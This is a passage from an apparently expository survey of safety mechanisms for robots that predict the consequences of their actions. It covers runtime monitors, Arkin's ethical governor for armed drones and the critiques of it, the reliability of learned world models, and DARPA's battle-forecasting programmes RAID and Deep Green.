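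### Monitoring a robot while it runs

A black box helps only after the event. Bremner and colleagues also pointed to a method that checks the assumptions behind a proof against the world while the robot is working, and alerts the robot when they no longer hold.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a monitor that does something similar and also looks ahead. The test case was a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear store. A model lists the sequences of events that the rover's design allows. For example, after a high radiation reading, the rover must return to the entrance and abort the mission. The monitor checks whether each new event fits the model. If it does, the monitor examines every way the mission could continue and reports any result that has become unavoidable.

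After a dangerous reading, the monitor reported two events before the rover aborted that the mission could not be completed. On a normal mission, it reported eight events before the end that the rover would cover every waypoint. It took about 2 milliseconds per event. But with an artificial model of 200 densely connected states, it needed more than 700 milliseconds per event and over six minutes of preparation.

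These forecasts are correct only if the model is accurate. If the rover does something the model does not allow, the monitor rejects the event and stops forecasting, so the operator at least knows that the earlier assurances no longer apply. The monitor cannot predict failures that the model leaves out, such as a broken wheel or a faulty sensor.

Other recent systems enforce rules without predicting anything. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes nine rules, each with ranked exceptions, for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to their diets. When a patient stops exercising, the robot normally shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it alerts a nurse. The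 system gave the correct instruction in all 750 randomly generated test cases, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But the test program supplied the facts directly, so the robot never had to work out whether a patient was in pain. The tests therefore covered the same step as the 2019 proof.

A correct decision rule can be of little use if its inputs are unreliable. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor with one simple rule: if the risk score for a task reaches a threshold, the robot arm moves to a safe position. That rule is easy to verify, but the score comes from a language model that the researchers trained to judge written descriptions of actions. The model judged about 73% of the descriptions correctly and passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones as acceptable.

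*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) addresses the predictions themselves. It studies a system that considers many theories of how the world works, updates their probabilities as data comes in, and calculates a cautious upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm. A consequence engine that did this could rule out an action because its theories predicted different outcomes, whereas the NAO acted on a single prediction, however doubtful. The limit is trustworthy only if at least one theory is close to the truth, and somebody still has to define harm as an event that either happens or does not.

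## A rule-based design for military robots: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the ethical governor to keep an armed robot within the law. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The US Army Research Office funded the work from 2006. The governor sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its weapons, and checks every attack the controller proposes. Vanderelst and Winfield later copied this position for the NAO's ethical layer. Arkin's governor mostly tests present facts against written rules and predicts very little.

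### How the governor tests an attack

As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the governor first turns what the robot knows into logical statements. It takes data from the sensors, the mission orders and outside intelligence, and produces statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It rebuilds this list every time the controller proposes an attack. The robot may fire only if the attack then passes five tests:

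1. A person has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need.
2. The robot is sufficiently certain of what the target is. Commanders set the threshold before the mission, and a robot that falls short of it can move to get a better view.
3. The attack breaks no prohibition. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to use weapons.
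4. At least one rule of engagement obliges the robot to attack.
5. Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected civilian harm acceptable.

Rules of engagement often allow soldiers to fire without requiring it, but under the fourth test the governor refuses any attack that is merely allowed. How much this restrains the robot depends on how broadly people write the obligations. One obligation the group used, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", covers a lot of attacks.

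In the fifth test, the governor searches for an acceptable weapon and release position, starting with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage for the others, and keeps the least harmful. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

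For the weapons' effects, Arkin's group made up some figures. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Radius of harm to soldiers | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb (500 lb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

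A second table, also hypothetical, sets how much civilian harm is acceptable according to the target's importance, graded from 1 to 5. A target graded 1 justifies no harm, a 2 low harm, a 3 or 4 medium harm, and a 5 high harm, with no upper limit.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

The group ran its demonstrations in MissionLab, its own robot simulator. In one, a drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and its controller proposes to attack every enemy it identifies. The drone finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north and a stationary taxi is to the south. The convoy's importance as a target is 2.

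Attacking the convoy itself breaks no prohibition, and the rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack it, so the governor goes on to the search. It selects the bomb and rejects a release position from which the blast would damage the hospital. It also rejects positions from which the blast would damage the apartment building, because that would be too much harm for a target of this importance. It chooses a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

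The governor never checked whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. It stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so it minimises harm across that weapon's release positions but not across all the weapons. By the group's figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000. One missile had a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, but all four would have had about a 59% chance if each hit or missed independently. The duty of precaution would at least require a commander to consider firing all four.

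The mission data and the simulator gave the drone most of the important facts, including the kill zone, the buildings, the target's importance, the weapons' effects and the rules. The drone identified the convoy and the taxi without difficulty. The governor had to work out which rules applied, which buildings and people fell inside each blast radius, and which position did the least harm. Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can tell targets from civilians, and concede that in most situations this was beyond the state of the art.

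### What the statements leave out

In another demonstration, loosely based on a real event, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

The funeral played no part in that decision, though many people would approve of the outcome. The published examples of the governor's statements record that the target was a group of soldiers, that the robot had identified them, and that they were in the kill zone and near a cultural landmark, but not that anyone was mourning. The landmark rule would have protected the soldiers equally if they had been firing mortars from between the graves, and it would have stopped protecting them if they had carried the coffin down the road, beyond the rule's range.

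The governor represents its situation sparsely, as a set of statements that are each true or false. It can take account of a feature of the situation only if somebody has written a statement for it. The Bristol robots stored more information, but they could not have recognised a funeral either.

### The prediction inside the governor

The search over weapons and positions resembles a consequence engine, with the estimated harm as its evaluation function. But the prediction is very narrow. The governor draws circles around the point of impact and counts what is inside them. It does not simulate how people will move between the decision and the explosion, or how they will respond to the explosion, for example by running for cover or coming to help the wounded.

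The taxi was stationary, so this did not matter in the demonstration. A bomb dropped from 5,000 metres takes about half a minute to fall. In that time a car at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres, about two-thirds of the radius within which the bomb supposedly endangers civilians. A taxi outside the circle when the bomb is released could be well inside it when the bomb lands.

The governor therefore differs from a consequence engine only in degree. An engineer could replace the circles with a simulation of moving people and keep the other four tests. The verified version of the NAO's ethical layer already combined simulated outcomes with logical rules in a similar way.

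Arkin's group also built a module, the ethical adaptor, that compares the civilian deaths and damage after the robot fires with the governor's estimate, in effect measuring the reality gap. If the real harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set amount, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt", which can only go up during a mission. As guilt passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it cannot fire at all until people have reviewed what happened. In the published example, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit with an estimate of no civilian casualties, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building.

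The adaptor limits the damage a bad estimator can do, but it does not correct the estimator, so the next attack relies on the same faulty figures. The adaptor also multiplies guilt by a factor that is lower for more important missions, so the same two deaths restrict the robot less when the mission matters more to commanders.

### Why Arkin wanted explicit rules

Arkin told the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, that he chose to work on a warfare robot instead of a babysitter robot because "the law is clear" in war, even if the situation is not. Unlike babysitting, war has laws and rules of engagement that already list many required and forbidden actions, so fairly simple logic can express them.

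Explicit rules are also traceable. When the governor vetoes an attack, it shows the operator which rule the attack would have broken. Changing a rule that encodes the laws of war requires two people's permission. The governor stores each rule with its origin, a description of the law behind it, and its logical form, so a military lawyer can check the program against the law without running it. The cemetery rule shows the need for such a check. Its description prohibits attacking cultural property, but its logical form prohibits attacking any target *near* cultural property, which is different and in some ways stricter.

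The third advantage is that the governor refuses by default. The robot holds its fire if it is unsure of the target, if a prohibition applies or if no obligation does. If a prohibition is missing, the governor may allow an attack it should have stopped, but it cannot start an attack that the controller did not propose. Refusing by default suits a weapon better than the robot beside the hole, which had to act to prevent harm. But a weapon's refusal can also lead to harm, for instance when the robot is defending civilians.

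People can overrule a refusal. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which handles authorisation before a mission and operators' overrides. The program is meant to ensure that a named person answers for each decision, but allowing overrides also means that the default holds only if the people in charge uphold it.

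The Army project included an online survey, which Arkin (2009) summarises in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. Of the respondents, 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. But 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life at all, although the typical respondent was a young, well-educated man who liked robots.

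### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's replies

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has been between Arkin and his critics. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* organises its literature survey as two "rounds" between them. One of the most persistent critics is Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at Sheffield. He is not the Sharkey who compared robot A to a cash machine.

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system". It gets information about the world only through perception software that other people have yet to build, so it cannot itself distinguish a wounded soldier from a baby. Sharkey also says it has no inference engine. That is not quite right, because the prototype had a small logic interpreter, but an interpreter can only draw conclusions from the statements it receives, so his main objection stands.

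Sharkey also doubted that anyone would build the missing part soon. In 2012 he thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. That was much too pessimistic, because AI models now routinely describe the people, clothing and vehicles in a photograph. His second point, which has held up better, was that a program needs a definition of a civilian, and Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Whether someone in ordinary clothes is taking part in the fighting depends on what they are doing and why, which a clearer picture does not always show.

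Arkin replies by narrowing the task. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2013) appeals to "bounded morality", meaning that the robot only has to behave well in the situations it was built for. Arkin (2015) suggests using such robots to clear rooms, counter snipers and guard the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, in wars between states and alongside human soldiers. Narrowing the task helps much more in a demilitarised zone, where there should be few civilians, than in clearing rooms, where families may be hiding.

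Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least collateral damage, and the US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. Sharkey imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where such software might reduce the deaths to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether the strike would achieve enough to justify those 50 deaths. Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander can decide that.

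The governor refuses some strikes as disproportionate, so it goes a little beyond the easy problem. But it decides which strikes to refuse by looking up the acceptable harm in a table. The people who fill in that table and those who grade the target from 1 to 5 make the hard judgement before the robot takes off, without knowing about the taxi.

Sharkey's third objection is that it would be unclear who was accountable when the robot made a mistake, because the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could all blame one another. Arkin answers that robots are not moral agents and that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon, but he does not specify which human. The responsibility advisor makes the responsibility of the person who authorises the mission clearer, but not who would be responsible for a fault in the perception software.

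Sharkey also objects to the vocabulary. He compares the guilt variable to a thermostat, which switches off the heat at a set temperature, and says an honest name would be "weapons disabler". Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that the robot feels nothing, but they also contend that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion". Sharkey replies that his refrigerator would then be compassionate for letting his children eat.

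Arkin's broader defence is that robots should be judged against human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot has none of these motives. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. He argues that if robots eventually followed the law better than soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them. In the meantime he supports a moratorium, and he says he would not oppose a ban if robots proved unable to meet that standard.

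Comparing the governor with soldiers is a fair test, but nobody has done it. The designers demonstrated the program with invented weapon data and a handful of scenes they wrote themselves. These demonstrations show that it applies its rules as intended, but they cannot show how often it would misidentify people. A robot that never takes revenge could still kill more civilians than soldiers do if it often mistook civilians for fighters.

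### Whether anyone has used it

In 2013 Arkin described the governor as a proof of concept tested in simulation and called the work "baby-steps". He has never presented it as ready for use. As of 2026, there is no public record of any military fielding it or of anyone testing it on an armed robot. The closest hardware tests, in Bristol, used unarmed NAO robots without the military rules.

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School criticised existing approaches to robot ethics as either too abstract or tied to one robot's software. They preferred to attach constraints to each task in a robot's mission orders, in a form that officers could read. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, a later paper written with engineers from the arms manufacturer Raytheon, develops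 the same idea.

Existing military systems each do part of the governor's job. Like the governor's search, Bugsplat estimated collateral damage, but it did so for human planners. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar signal, applies a static rule with no person involved. It looks up the signal in a database and dives at the radar if it is not friendly. As Sharkey points out, the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

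## Robots that learn their simulator from data

In the designs described so far, people supplied what the robot needed to make predictions. That is manageable for a bare floor with two tables, but nobody can write down in advance how every towel folds or every cup tips over. Many robots now use a learned world model, an internal model trained on recordings. If the model is action-conditioned, it predicts how the present scene will look after a proposed action, so it can serve as the simulator in a consequence engine.

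### Training the model and planning with it

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta in two stages. In the first, they hid patches of more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict what was missing. An encoder turns each image into a grid of numbers that summarise it, and the network predicted those numbers instead of pixels. It therefore didn't have to predict unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

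Internet videos don't record a robot's commands, so the first stage could not teach the network what a robot's actions do. For the second stage, the group used under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm remote-controlled by people. The recordings give the gripper's position, its angle and how far open it is four times a second, and the group treated the change from one frame to the next as the action. A second network learned to predict the next frame's summary from the frames and actions so far. Its training error was the total difference between the numbers in the predicted summary and those in the real one. The group also trained it to predict two steps ahead from its own first prediction, so it would learn to cope with its own mistakes.

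To set the robot a task, people give it a photograph of the result they want, such as a cup in the gripper. The robot then works through a loop:

1. It encodes the current camera image and the photograph of the goal.
2. It draws 800 candidate actions at random.
3. It predicts the scene that each action would produce.
4. It scores each action by the total difference between the predicted scene and the goal, where a lower score is better.
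5. It draws 800 new actions similar to the best ones and scores those, for ten rounds in all.
6. It carries out the action that the search has settled on, takes a new image and starts again.

This is very close to the loop that Blum and colleagues ran in the corridor. But the corridor engine simulated about nine actions per decision, each for several seconds, and decided twice a second. V-JEPA 2 makes 8,000 predictions per decision, each only one step ahead, and takes 16 seconds on one graphics card. A person at normal walking pace covers more than 20 metres in that time. The delay doesn't matter on a table where nothing moves unless the arm moves it. The V-JEPA 2 group also tried Cosmos, a model that generates video, which took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates.

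Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arms reached a target point in empty space in every trial, but succeeded less often when they had to handle objects.

| Task | Success with a cup | Success with a box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 65% | 25% |
| Move while holding the object | 75% | 75% |
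| Pick up and place | 80% | 65% |

For the last task, the robot also received photographs of two intermediate stages, so it did not have to plan the whole sequence. The group had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move. In the corridor test, the engineers traced a similar error to their misaligned motion-capture system, but a learned model has no such setting to correct.

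*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and faster successor to V-JEPA 2. The group trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on about 6,700 hours of activity from 12 kinds of robot. The planner compares 4,096 five-step sequences in each round of its search. Each plan takes several seconds even on many graphics cards, which the group says is not real time. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted and held it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it in 27%. V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place rate was much higher, but this robot had only a photograph of the final result.

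Zholus and colleagues also measured how much training each ability needed in simulated kitchens. Moving the arm to a chosen point took about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, getting round an obstacle took about ten times as many, and pushing an object towards a target took about a hundred times as many. The models therefore learned last how the arm affects other things, which is what a consequence engine most needs to predict. Larger models may not do much better, because the group found that prediction errors were already close to the lowest level its data allowed.

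### Scoring harm in an unlabelled prediction

V-JEPA 2's planner scores an action only by how close it comes to the goal photograph, so knocking over a glass on the way doesn't worsen the score unless the glass affects that comparison. Adding a penalty for harm is harder than it was for Winfield, because the Bristol simulators output positions, and a programmer can easily write a rule about the distance between a person and a hole. V-JEPA 2 outputs about 360,000 numbers (1,408 for each of 256 grid cells), and none is labelled as the position of a person's hand.

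A designer who wanted the robot to avoid the hand would probably have to train another network to recognise a collision in those numbers, and that network would also make mistakes. The formal proofs for the NAO would still cover the choice between outcomes, but one more unproved step would come before it.

Accident investigators would have trouble too. Zholus and colleagues built a decoder that turns their model's predictions into video, which would be natural to store in an ethical black box. But the model predicts only every fourth frame, and the decoder generates the other three. The planner never uses the decoder, so an investigator could see a convincing collision or near-miss that played no part in the robot's decision.

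### Checking predictions against real recordings

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven such models predict what really happens by comparing their output with recordings of real actions. In the 335 recorded episodes, most about two minutes long, robots and human hands picked up fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. Each model received the first image and the full list of movements, and generated a video of what should follow. About 40% of the attempts failed in the episodes that people performed or controlled, so a model that always predicted success would often be wrong.

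The benchmark scores several things from 0 to 100. For the outcome score, an AI model that can interpret images checks the predicted video against facts about the real one, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup. The score is roughly the percentage of checks that the prediction passes. These are the results for AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, when people controlled it:

| Model | Outcome score, first 30 seconds | Outcome score, whole episode | Overall score, first 30 seconds | Overall score, whole episode |
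|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |

Even the best model got more than a quarter of the outcomes wrong in the first half-minute. In one example, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit that the predicted video showed it picking up. In another, the predicted arm moved much as the real one did, but a drawer that was closed in reality stayed open in the video.

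The models were much better at predicting the arm than the object it handled. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for how closely the arm's predicted position matched its real one, but 45.4 for the object. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1, and all seven models showed a gap between arm and object. The arm is easier to predict because the model receives its movements as input. A safety check depends more on the object score, because the harm usually happens to whatever the arm touches.

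Accuracy also fell over longer sequences. GE-Sim's overall score was 86.1 over the first ten seconds and 63.4 over two minutes. Each predicted frame becomes the starting point for the next, so errors build up. The two-minute test is harder than what most robots would face, because a robot that plans as V-JEPA 2 does takes a new image and replans after every action. But replanning only helps if the harm can still be avoided when the new image arrives.

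Training can slow this decline. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models to predict two steps ahead from their own output, and found that larger models were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle. When they extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, the errors fell and the larger models were clearly better.

### Why the models expect success

Duan and colleagues give the missed fruit as an example but do not say how often such mistakes happen. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took recordings of a simulated robot completing a task and altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting the approach. They ran the altered actions in the simulator to see which failed. A published model that scores actions by their expected success gave 79% of the 484 failures a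 score above 0.5.

The model could not distinguish successful actions from failures, as its average scores for the two differed by only 0.002. Its scores were not simply too high, since it gave 30% of the successful actions a score of 0.5 or less.

Learned simulators can wrongly predict success partly because people mostly record robots doing things properly. *MiraBench* (2026) reports on a model that received a written instruction in which a humanoid robot tries and fails to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of the robot lifting it cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes this to training on mostly successful recordings, which led the model to produce the usual result instead of the one described.

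A second cause, according to Xu and colleagues, is that each situation in the training data usually comes with only one action. Suppose that in every recording where the gripper is around a cup, it closes firmly and the cup rises. A network can predict all these recordings perfectly by learning that cups rise when grippers are around them, without learning that the firmness of the grip matters. If a planner then tests a loose grip, the network still predicts that the cup will rise.

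Xu and colleagues retrained the model on their altered recordings, both the failures and the ones that still succeeded. The share of failures with a score above 0.5 fell to 30%, or 38% on average over four training runs. The gap between the average scores for successes and failures also grew. In a comparison with equal numbers of failures, the gap was 0.124 with the altered recordings and 0.014 with failures that the robot had produced on its own. This suggests that the model needs examples of different actions tried from the same starting point, and that adding failures to the data is not enough.

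They repeated the test with a video-generating model and a real robot arm that moved a cup. When the model was trained only on successes, its predictions for 27 of 30 failed attempts looked more like success than failure. Training with the altered recordings reduced this to 10 in one run and 12 in another.

After retraining, however, the model wrongly rejected 38% of successful actions, up from 30%. It still could not distinguish success from failure on a set of longer tasks that the new recordings did not cover. It gave nearly everything in that set a low score, so it missed few failures but rejected 99% of the successes. In a different simulated kitchen, a version trained on altered grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, although longer training raised this to 26.

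*Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found a smaller benefit from a different mix of failures. When half of the training experience was failed contact with objects, the error in the object's predicted position was 10 to 12% lower than after training on successes alone. About 20% of the attempts in Duan and colleagues' AgiBot training set were also failures, but the models trained on it still made the errors in the table.

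### What optimism does to a safety check

Suppose half of a robot's candidate actions would fail, and the robot discards every action that scores 0.5 or less. With the original model's error rates, 53% of the remaining actions would fail, which is slightly worse than with no check. With the retrained model, 33% would still fail.

Winfield argued that an engine that wrongly allows an unsafe action leaves the robot no worse off than it would be without one. This is plausible when an ordinary controller proposes a few sensible actions and the engine only removes some of them. V-JEPA 2's planner instead searches thousands of random actions for the one with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts good results for a few of them, the search will tend to pick those. The planner could then choose a dangerous action that no ordinary controller would have proposed.

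These experiments measured failed tasks, not injuries. Injuries are probably harder to learn to predict, because robot recordings contain many dropped cups but hardly any injured people. Xu and colleagues collected failures by having robots carry out bad actions, which researchers can't do when the actions would injure people. Designers could use dummies or a hand-built simulator instead, but the learned model would then predict injuries only as well as the dummy or simulator reproduced them. They would also face the Bristol group's problem of having to decide in advance how people behave.

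### Predicting people

None of these tests measured harm or near-misses to people, so they do not show that a learned world model makes a robot safer for people nearby. The evidence on how well such models predict people is indirect.

Assran and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2 could predict what someone in a kitchen would do next. The model received video from a camera worn by the cook, and the video ended one second before the next action began. The model then made five guesses from a list of 3,568 actions, such as "wash sink". The right action was among the five 39.7% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. This is far better than chance, but the model still missed more often than not, and it did worse when it had to predict further ahead.

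It is hard to tell from the score how safe a robot using the model would be. One of the model's mistakes was to guess a packet of spices when the cook handled a packet of tea, which would make no difference to a robot standing nearby. The robot would need to predict where the cook's arm will be, and the test did not measure that. Stratton and colleagues did measure people's positions, and even their best forecasts missed by about a metre.

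The kitchen test also had no robot in it. A consequence engine has to predict how a person will react to each action the robot might take, such as whether they will step back or reach out if the arm swings towards them. The corridor robot could predict its proxies' reactions because they ran a known program. V-JEPA 2 learned about people from videos without robot actions, and about robot actions from short clips of an arm at a table. It probably learned little from either about how people respond to robots.

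Duan and colleagues' episodes with human hands suggest that the models fall well short even on an easier problem. The models received the hand's movements, so they had only to show the hand and its effects, not guess what the person would do. The best model scored 39.7 for the hand and 15.2 for the object on how closely the predicted image matched the real one around the point of contact. Unlike the models tested on robots, these models had no extra training on the hand recordings. Such training would probably improve the scores.

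### Using the world model only in training

Prediction is slow, so some designers use it only to train the robot. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) describes one such design, Fast-WAM. During training, one part of the network predicts future video and another predicts the robot's actions, both from the same summary of the current image. Learning to predict the video therefore also shapes the summary used to predict actions. When the robot acts, it skips the video prediction and chooses an action directly from the current image.

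*Cette IA permet à un robot d’anticiper les conséquences de ses gestes* (Adrien, 2026) describes ForeWAM, a related system from a team with links to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. During training, an additional model processes the scene before and after each action and helps ForeWAM identify which changes matter. The finished robot runs without that model. It still represents possible changes internally, but doesn't produce images of them. It succeeded in 96.7% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks.

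A robot can therefore do very well on familiar tasks without generating a picture of the future. *iWAM* (2026) compares Fast-WAM with a system that generates the future before choosing an action. The two did equally well in settings like those in the training data, but Fast-WAM fell well behind on new tasks and in new surroundings. This is a serious loss for safety, because the main reason to prefer simulation to static rules was its ability to cope with situations nobody foresaw.

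Both papers propose a compromise. *iWAM* replaces the full prediction with a quick estimate of the information that matters for choosing an action. The other design predicts a short sequence of intended changes and uses it to guide the robot's movements. Each keeps some of the benefit of looking ahead with much less computation, but the predictions are meant to help the robot finish its task rather than show whether somebody will get hurt.

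A robot that skips prediction also produces no separate predicted outcome for an ethical layer's evaluation function to score or for a black box to record. If the robot hits someone, investigators therefore cannot find out whether it failed to foresee the collision or foresaw it and went ahead.

Designers could keep the fast controller and add a world model to check its proposed actions, which is how the NAO's ethical layer worked. Zholus and colleagues note that a model like theirs can evaluate any controller's actions. Checking one proposal takes far less computing than searching through thousands, so the check could be fast enough to use near people. Without the search, the robot would also stop favoring actions that look good only because of the model's errors, though the check would still pass many bad actions if the model wrongly predicted that they would succeed.

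## Military programmes that simulate a battle before a decision

In the nineteenth century the Prussian army began training its staff officers with *Kriegsspiel*, a game in which two teams made moves and an umpire judged the results. Computers now do much of the umpire's work, and a few programmes have tried to forecast a battle while it is still going on. These programmes are the military systems most similar to the consequence engine, but they advise a commander, who can ignore them, and do not control a robot.

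### RAID: the enemy's next half-hour

From 2004 to 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID). Its software gave an officer commanding troops in a city a forecast of how a gun battle would develop. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the version that DARPA tested in 2005, which forecast up to 30 minutes ahead.

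RAID started with the position and strength of every team, data on each side's weapons, and a three-dimensional map that included doors and windows. It inferred the enemy teams' emotions and goals from their behaviour, using a network of probabilities that linked the three. A separate module looked for feints. Because each side's best move depends on the other's, RAID worked out moves for both sides together. The commander saw the result as an animated map, with the predicted enemy moves in red and the recommended friendly moves in blue.

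This kind of planning produces a far larger search tree than the corridor robot's. Ownby and Kott put the complexity of the problem at 10 to the power of 10,700. RAID therefore used a few rules of thumb to follow only the most promising branches, and it produced a new forecast in two minutes on average and five at most.

The tests took place in an Army combat simulator. Eighteen four-soldier teams and five armoured vehicles faced 20 three-person teams of insurgents in a square kilometre of city, on missions such as protecting buildings or rescuing a downed aircrew. Experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics. The same commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts who made the forecasts themselves. The insurgent players could not tell whether they were facing RAID or the human staff.

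The commander scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs of games. This is weak evidence, since a tossed coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 18 about a quarter of the time. In the second experiment's nine pairs, the commander averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. The score combined progress on the mission, enemy deaths, and the avoidance of friendly and civilian casualties. Ownby and Kott report the difference as statistically significant at the 81% level, below the usual 95%.

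RAID had a clearer lead in forecasting where the enemy would go, with an average error half the size of the staff's. In some games its forecasts were right to within one building for 19 of the 20 enemy teams. An error of that size could mean expecting a team to pass on one side of a building when it went round the other. A commander deciding where to send a platoon can tolerate that error, but a weapon aimed at the wrong side of the building would hit whoever was there. RAID also detected four of the enemy's nine feints, and the staff detected three.

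RAID had to predict people who were trying to beat it, which is harder than predicting the Bristol robots' proxies. But prediction was easier in the 2005 games than it would be in a battle, because both sides knew where everybody was. The players were also in no danger. RAID identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did, but the experimenters had told certain players which emotions to act out.

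### Better than the staff, but how good?

Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report later games in which the commander initially knew the location of only 20 to 25% of the opposing force. They measured how well RAID and the staff could estimate the enemy's current positions, before any forecasting. They drew a circle around each estimated position and enlarged all the circles until half of the enemy's real positions fell inside one, so smaller circles meant a better estimate.

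| Measure | RAID | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates needing circles of 50 m or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |
| Radius that was enough for 60% of estimates | 76 m | 115 m |

RAID did much better than the staff. But the measure ignores the half of the enemy outside the circles, however far away they were. Kott and Milks acknowledge that a measure covering 60% of the enemy might have led to quite different conclusions.

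They also discuss what it means to validate such a system. Let *S* be the true situation, *S*′ the software's estimate and *S*″ the estimate of human experts. A test against reality asks whether the error is usually below some acceptable limit δ:

P(|*S* − *S*′| < δ) > θ

Here θ is the lowest acceptable probability of staying within the limit. Kott and Milks prefer to ask whether the software usually comes closer than the experts:

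P(|*S* − *S*′| < |*S* − *S*″|) > θ

Their reason is that the error in the first formula depends on how well the sensors work and how well the enemy hides, as well as on the software. Comparing the software with experts who have the same information largely removes those influences. Real battles were also hard to use, because they found very few with accurate enough records of where the enemy had been.

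The second formula is a fair way to judge software that replaces a staff. But it has no δ, so a system can be wrong by any amount and still pass, as long as the experts are usually worse. Someone near the target is exposed to the whole error, including the part caused by bad sensors or a clever enemy.

RAID took non-combatants into account in its forecasts, and the simulator included civilians caught in the fire, but both papers measure accuracy only for fighters, not how well RAID predicted where civilians would go.

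Kott and Milks cite reports from 2007 and 2008 that the US Army was adopting RAID for its intelligence and command systems. A company commander used RAID from a vehicle during an exercise with real soldiers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, but Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for that exercise.

### Deep Green: a graph of futures

DARPA's next attempt, Deep Green, was more ambitious. *Beyond Chess*, published by ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, describes it as the vision of Colonel John Surdu, who managed the programme. Deep Green was meant to prepare options before the commander needed them, by generating choices for every side in an operation and estimating the likelihood of many possible futures.

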